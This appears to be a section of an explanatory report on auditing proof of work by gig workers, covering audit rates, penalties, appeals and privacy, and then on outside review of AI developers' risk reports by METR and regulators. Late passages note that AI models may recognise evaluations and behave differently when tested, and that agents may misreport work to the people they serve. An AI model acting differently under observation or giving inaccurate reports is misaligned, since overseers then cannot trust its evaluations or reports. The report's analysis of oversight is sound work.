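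Suppose 5% of shop reports are false, and a $10 visit to the shop has a 90% chance of exposing a false one. Each false report costs the map company $300 but costs the firm running the agent only $50. A visit is then worth $13.50 on average to the map company but only $2.25 to the firm, so an agent that serves the firm's interests will not pay for it.

Huang and colleagues also found that a better AI can lead some employees to delegate too much and do worse work for their employer. Similarly, even the map company might stop checking if only 1% of shop reports were false, because it would then gain just $2.70 from each $10 visit. But the prospect of a check may be keeping faking rare, so the company should set an audit rate in advance and stick to it even when the audits find nothing.

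The results should also go straight to the company, so that it can compare them with what the agent told it. An auditor who tries the shop door then checks both the worker's report and the agent's. If the auditor's finding and the agent's report disagree, the worker's original submission will help show who was responsible, so the company needs to keep it along with the agent's summary.

### How many tasks to audit

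In the earlier model, a 19% chance of detection was enough to deter a worker who saved $14 by faking and stood to lose $75 if caught.

If only audits catch fakes, and each audit exposes 90% of them, the required audit rate is

14 / (0.9 × 75) ≈ 21%.

At $10 an audit, that adds about $2.10 to the average cost of a task, while auditing every task would add $10. The $10 figure is based on an auditor visiting several shops on one trip.

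The answer depends heavily on what workers lose when an audit exposes them.

| Loss beyond the fee | Required chance of detection | Tasks to audit | Average audit cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 62% | $6.22 |
| $20 | 31% | 35% | $3.46 |
| $50 | 19% | 21% | $2.07 |
| $200 | 6% | 7% | $0.69 |

The $20 row describes a worker who can replace a banned account for $20. The $200 row looks attractive, but few people hired for a $25 job would agree to risk that much, and a mistaken penalty would be very harsh.

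Even a weak photo check can make audits cheaper. If it catches 10% of fakes, rejects no honest work, and the workers it catches face the same penalty as those caught by an audit, the company needs to audit only about 11% of accepted tasks, which roughly halves the cost.

These figures depend on workers knowing the audit rate and believing it. Someone on their first job can't tell whether a warning about audits is true. The platform could publish the number of audits it carried out each month and their results, without revealing which shops it will audit next.

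### Estimating how much faking goes on

Random audits also let the company estimate the share of workers' proof that is fake, a figure this report has lacked so far. If a share *q* of tasks would fail an audit, the chance that 300 randomly chosen tasks all pass is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *q* is about 1%. If all 300 pass, the company can therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the share of tasks that would fail. Because audits miss a tenth of the fakes, the limit on the share that is fake is about 1.1%.

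Those audits would cost $3,000. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits and $30,000, so ruling out rare faking costs a company much more than ruling out widespread faking. If 6 of the 300 audits found fakes, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This estimate doesn't account for fakes that the audits miss.

Companies often prefer to audit suspicious work, which catches more fakes per audit but can make faking look more common than it is. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 tasks. The company audits all 100 and finds 20 fakes, then audits a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 2. That is 22 fakes in 190 audits, or nearly 12%. But the company audited only one in ten unflagged tasks, so the 2 fakes it found there suggest about 20 among all 900. Adding the 20 flagged fakes gives a best estimate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

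Workers who learn to avoid the flags would face only a 10% audit rate, which is too low to deter them. Targeted audits should therefore be done in addition to the random 21%.

The 300 audits also need to cover many workers. If three people did all the tasks, 300 clean audits would show that those three were honest but reveal very little about anyone else. The estimate describes how workers behave while audits are in force. To learn how they would behave without audits, researchers would have to randomly vary the advertised audit rate across groups and measure faking the same way in each.

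### Who checks the checker?

An auditor hired through the same marketplace can also fake a visit. Because most shops keep their listed hours, two people who both invent a visit will usually agree that nothing has changed. The company can test auditors by sending them to shops it knows have closed. Each test costs a full audit fee and produces no new information about the shop, so the company would use such tests sparingly.

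Who chooses and pays the checker also matters. The Gujarat auditors reported far more honestly after a reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. On a marketplace, the buyer saves money when a checker rejects work, while a platform that takes a commission on completed jobs earns money when the checker accepts it. Paying checkers from a shared fund and assigning them at random would reduce both conflicts. But someone would have to pay into the fund, and a randomly assigned checker might know little about the task.

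### Excuses, appeals and ratings

The nurses in Udaipur used exemptions to get around their time clocks, so a company needs to audit excuses as well as photographs. A false excuse takes as little effort as a fake photograph and earns the same fee, so the same 21% audit rate would deter it if audits were as likely to expose it. They may be less likely to, because a street that was closed in the morning can be open by the time someone checks in the afternoon.

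The company could also pay less for excused jobs. If it accepts nine excuses in ten, it must pay at most about $12 for each so that inventing one is less profitable than going to the shop. But a worker who spends $15 getting to a street that really is closed then loses money. A cap on excuses also penalizes honest workers, since someone who works in a flood-prone area will use up the allowance on genuine excuses. At the least, the agent should count excused jobs separately from completed ones, so that its user can see if the number rises.

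Appeals protect honest workers, but dishonest workers will also appeal, because they have already lost the fee. In the earlier example, the verifier rejected about 88 of 1,000 submissions. Settling every appeal with a $10 visit would cost up to $880, or 88 cents per submission. The company should also audit some rejections that nobody appeals, since workers may complain less when the judge is an AI. Otherwise it could keep rejecting honest work without finding out.

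A good reputation gives workers something to lose, but a rating based on unchecked jobs can reward successful fakes. Ratings would be more informative if only audited jobs counted towards them, though newcomers would then need more checking. If the company audited 62% of a worker's first five jobs and 21% of the next fifteen, the average cost would be $3.11 a job. The worker could still sell the account after earning a good rating.

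### Paying for results

Sometimes a requester can pay for the result and ask for less proof. For instance, a customer who receives a parcel can confirm the delivery. For the map company, the valuable result is discovering that a listing is wrong.

Suppose the company offers a $50 bonus for each confirmed change, and 5% of shops have changed. An honest worker would earn an average of $2.50 more per visit, while someone who always reports that the shop is open as listed would earn nothing extra. This would lower the required audit rate from 21% to 17%, saving about 37 cents a task. The bonus would cost much more than it saves unless the company reduces the basic fee or values the extra care.

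Paying by results also makes workers bear more risk. Someone who carefully visits 20 shops and finds that none have changed earns no bonus, and a person holding an advertising sign could lose a day's pay because it rained.

### Privacy and the burden on honest workers

Honest workers have to supply every extra piece of proof a requester demands. YeckehZaare found that 71% of eligible listings asked for more than one kind of evidence and 24% required workers to use or verify an outside account. Some of these requirements may have been part of the task itself, but workers still can't tell from the advertised price how much they will have to reveal about themselves.

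Extra proof can also cost honest workers more than it saves the company. In the earlier example, making a video took an honest worker another $2 worth of time and added $6 to the cost of faking. With a $50 penalty, requiring the video would reduce the necessary audit rate from 21% to about 15%, saving the company 59 cents a task.

Random audits can replace much of this surveillance. An auditor who visits 210 of 1,000 shops doesn't need recordings of workers' journeys, and most workers only need to submit a simple photograph. Random selection is also fairer than choosing photographs that look odd, which may single out workers with cheap phones.

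Checking work afterward is possible only if something is left to inspect. An auditor can visit a shop the next day but can't hear a conversation that has ended or taste a drink that someone has finished. For such tasks, the requester may have to accept more uncertainty, watch a random sample of the tasks as they happen, or hire someone it already trusts.

Audits also need a penalty, and a ban has little effect if the worker can return under another name, so some form of identification is hard to avoid. The platform could verify identity once and keep the documents to itself, instead of letting every requester collect them. Fewer strangers would then hold a photograph of a worker's passport, but a leak from the platform would do more damage than a leak from one requester.

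### When AI developers report on themselves

AI developers also supply evidence about their own conduct. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes risk reports assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It also sets the thresholds it measures itself against, whereas a worker sent to a shop can't change the criteria for judging their work. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research, though there may be good reasons for such a change.

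Anthropic reported in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. According to Brinsa, it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

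Anthropic's public statement was not a fabrication, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers of the public version could not see how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Outside reviews vary in how much they can uncover. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. Such a review can find weak arguments, but like a closer look at a worker's photograph, it examines the reported proof rather than the work itself.

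METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing came closer to direct inspection. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic could refuse requests for information, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Openness does carry that risk, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

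Self-reports can still reveal embarrassing facts. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap. But readers can't tell from such a disclosure how many other problems a company has missed or left out.

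From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The regulator would then have to find enough qualified people and trust more people with commercial secrets.

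### Where the comparison with field workers breaks down

The audit-rate calculation assumes that people who cheat can lose money. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so a fine would have to fall on its operator or developer, who could retrain it or switch to another model. Errors across copies of an agent are also less independent than those of 300 nurses, because every copy may share the same weakness. After an update, the company would need to restart its count of clean audits.

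Agents are easier to test in that researchers can run the same task thousands of times. But an agent that recognises a test may behave differently, much as a doctor will turn up at the clinic when expecting an inspector. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, warning that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a regulator can't audit 300 companies and calculate a rate of false reporting. It could sample 300 incident records or agent runs within one company, as long as the company doesn't choose the sample. A 1% upper limit might be acceptable for errors on a map, but it would offer little reassurance about failures that could cause a catastrophe.

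Many statements in a risk report are also judgments, which are harder to check than whether a shop was locked. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on the company's progress, so a second honest auditor with full access might have reached a different estimate.
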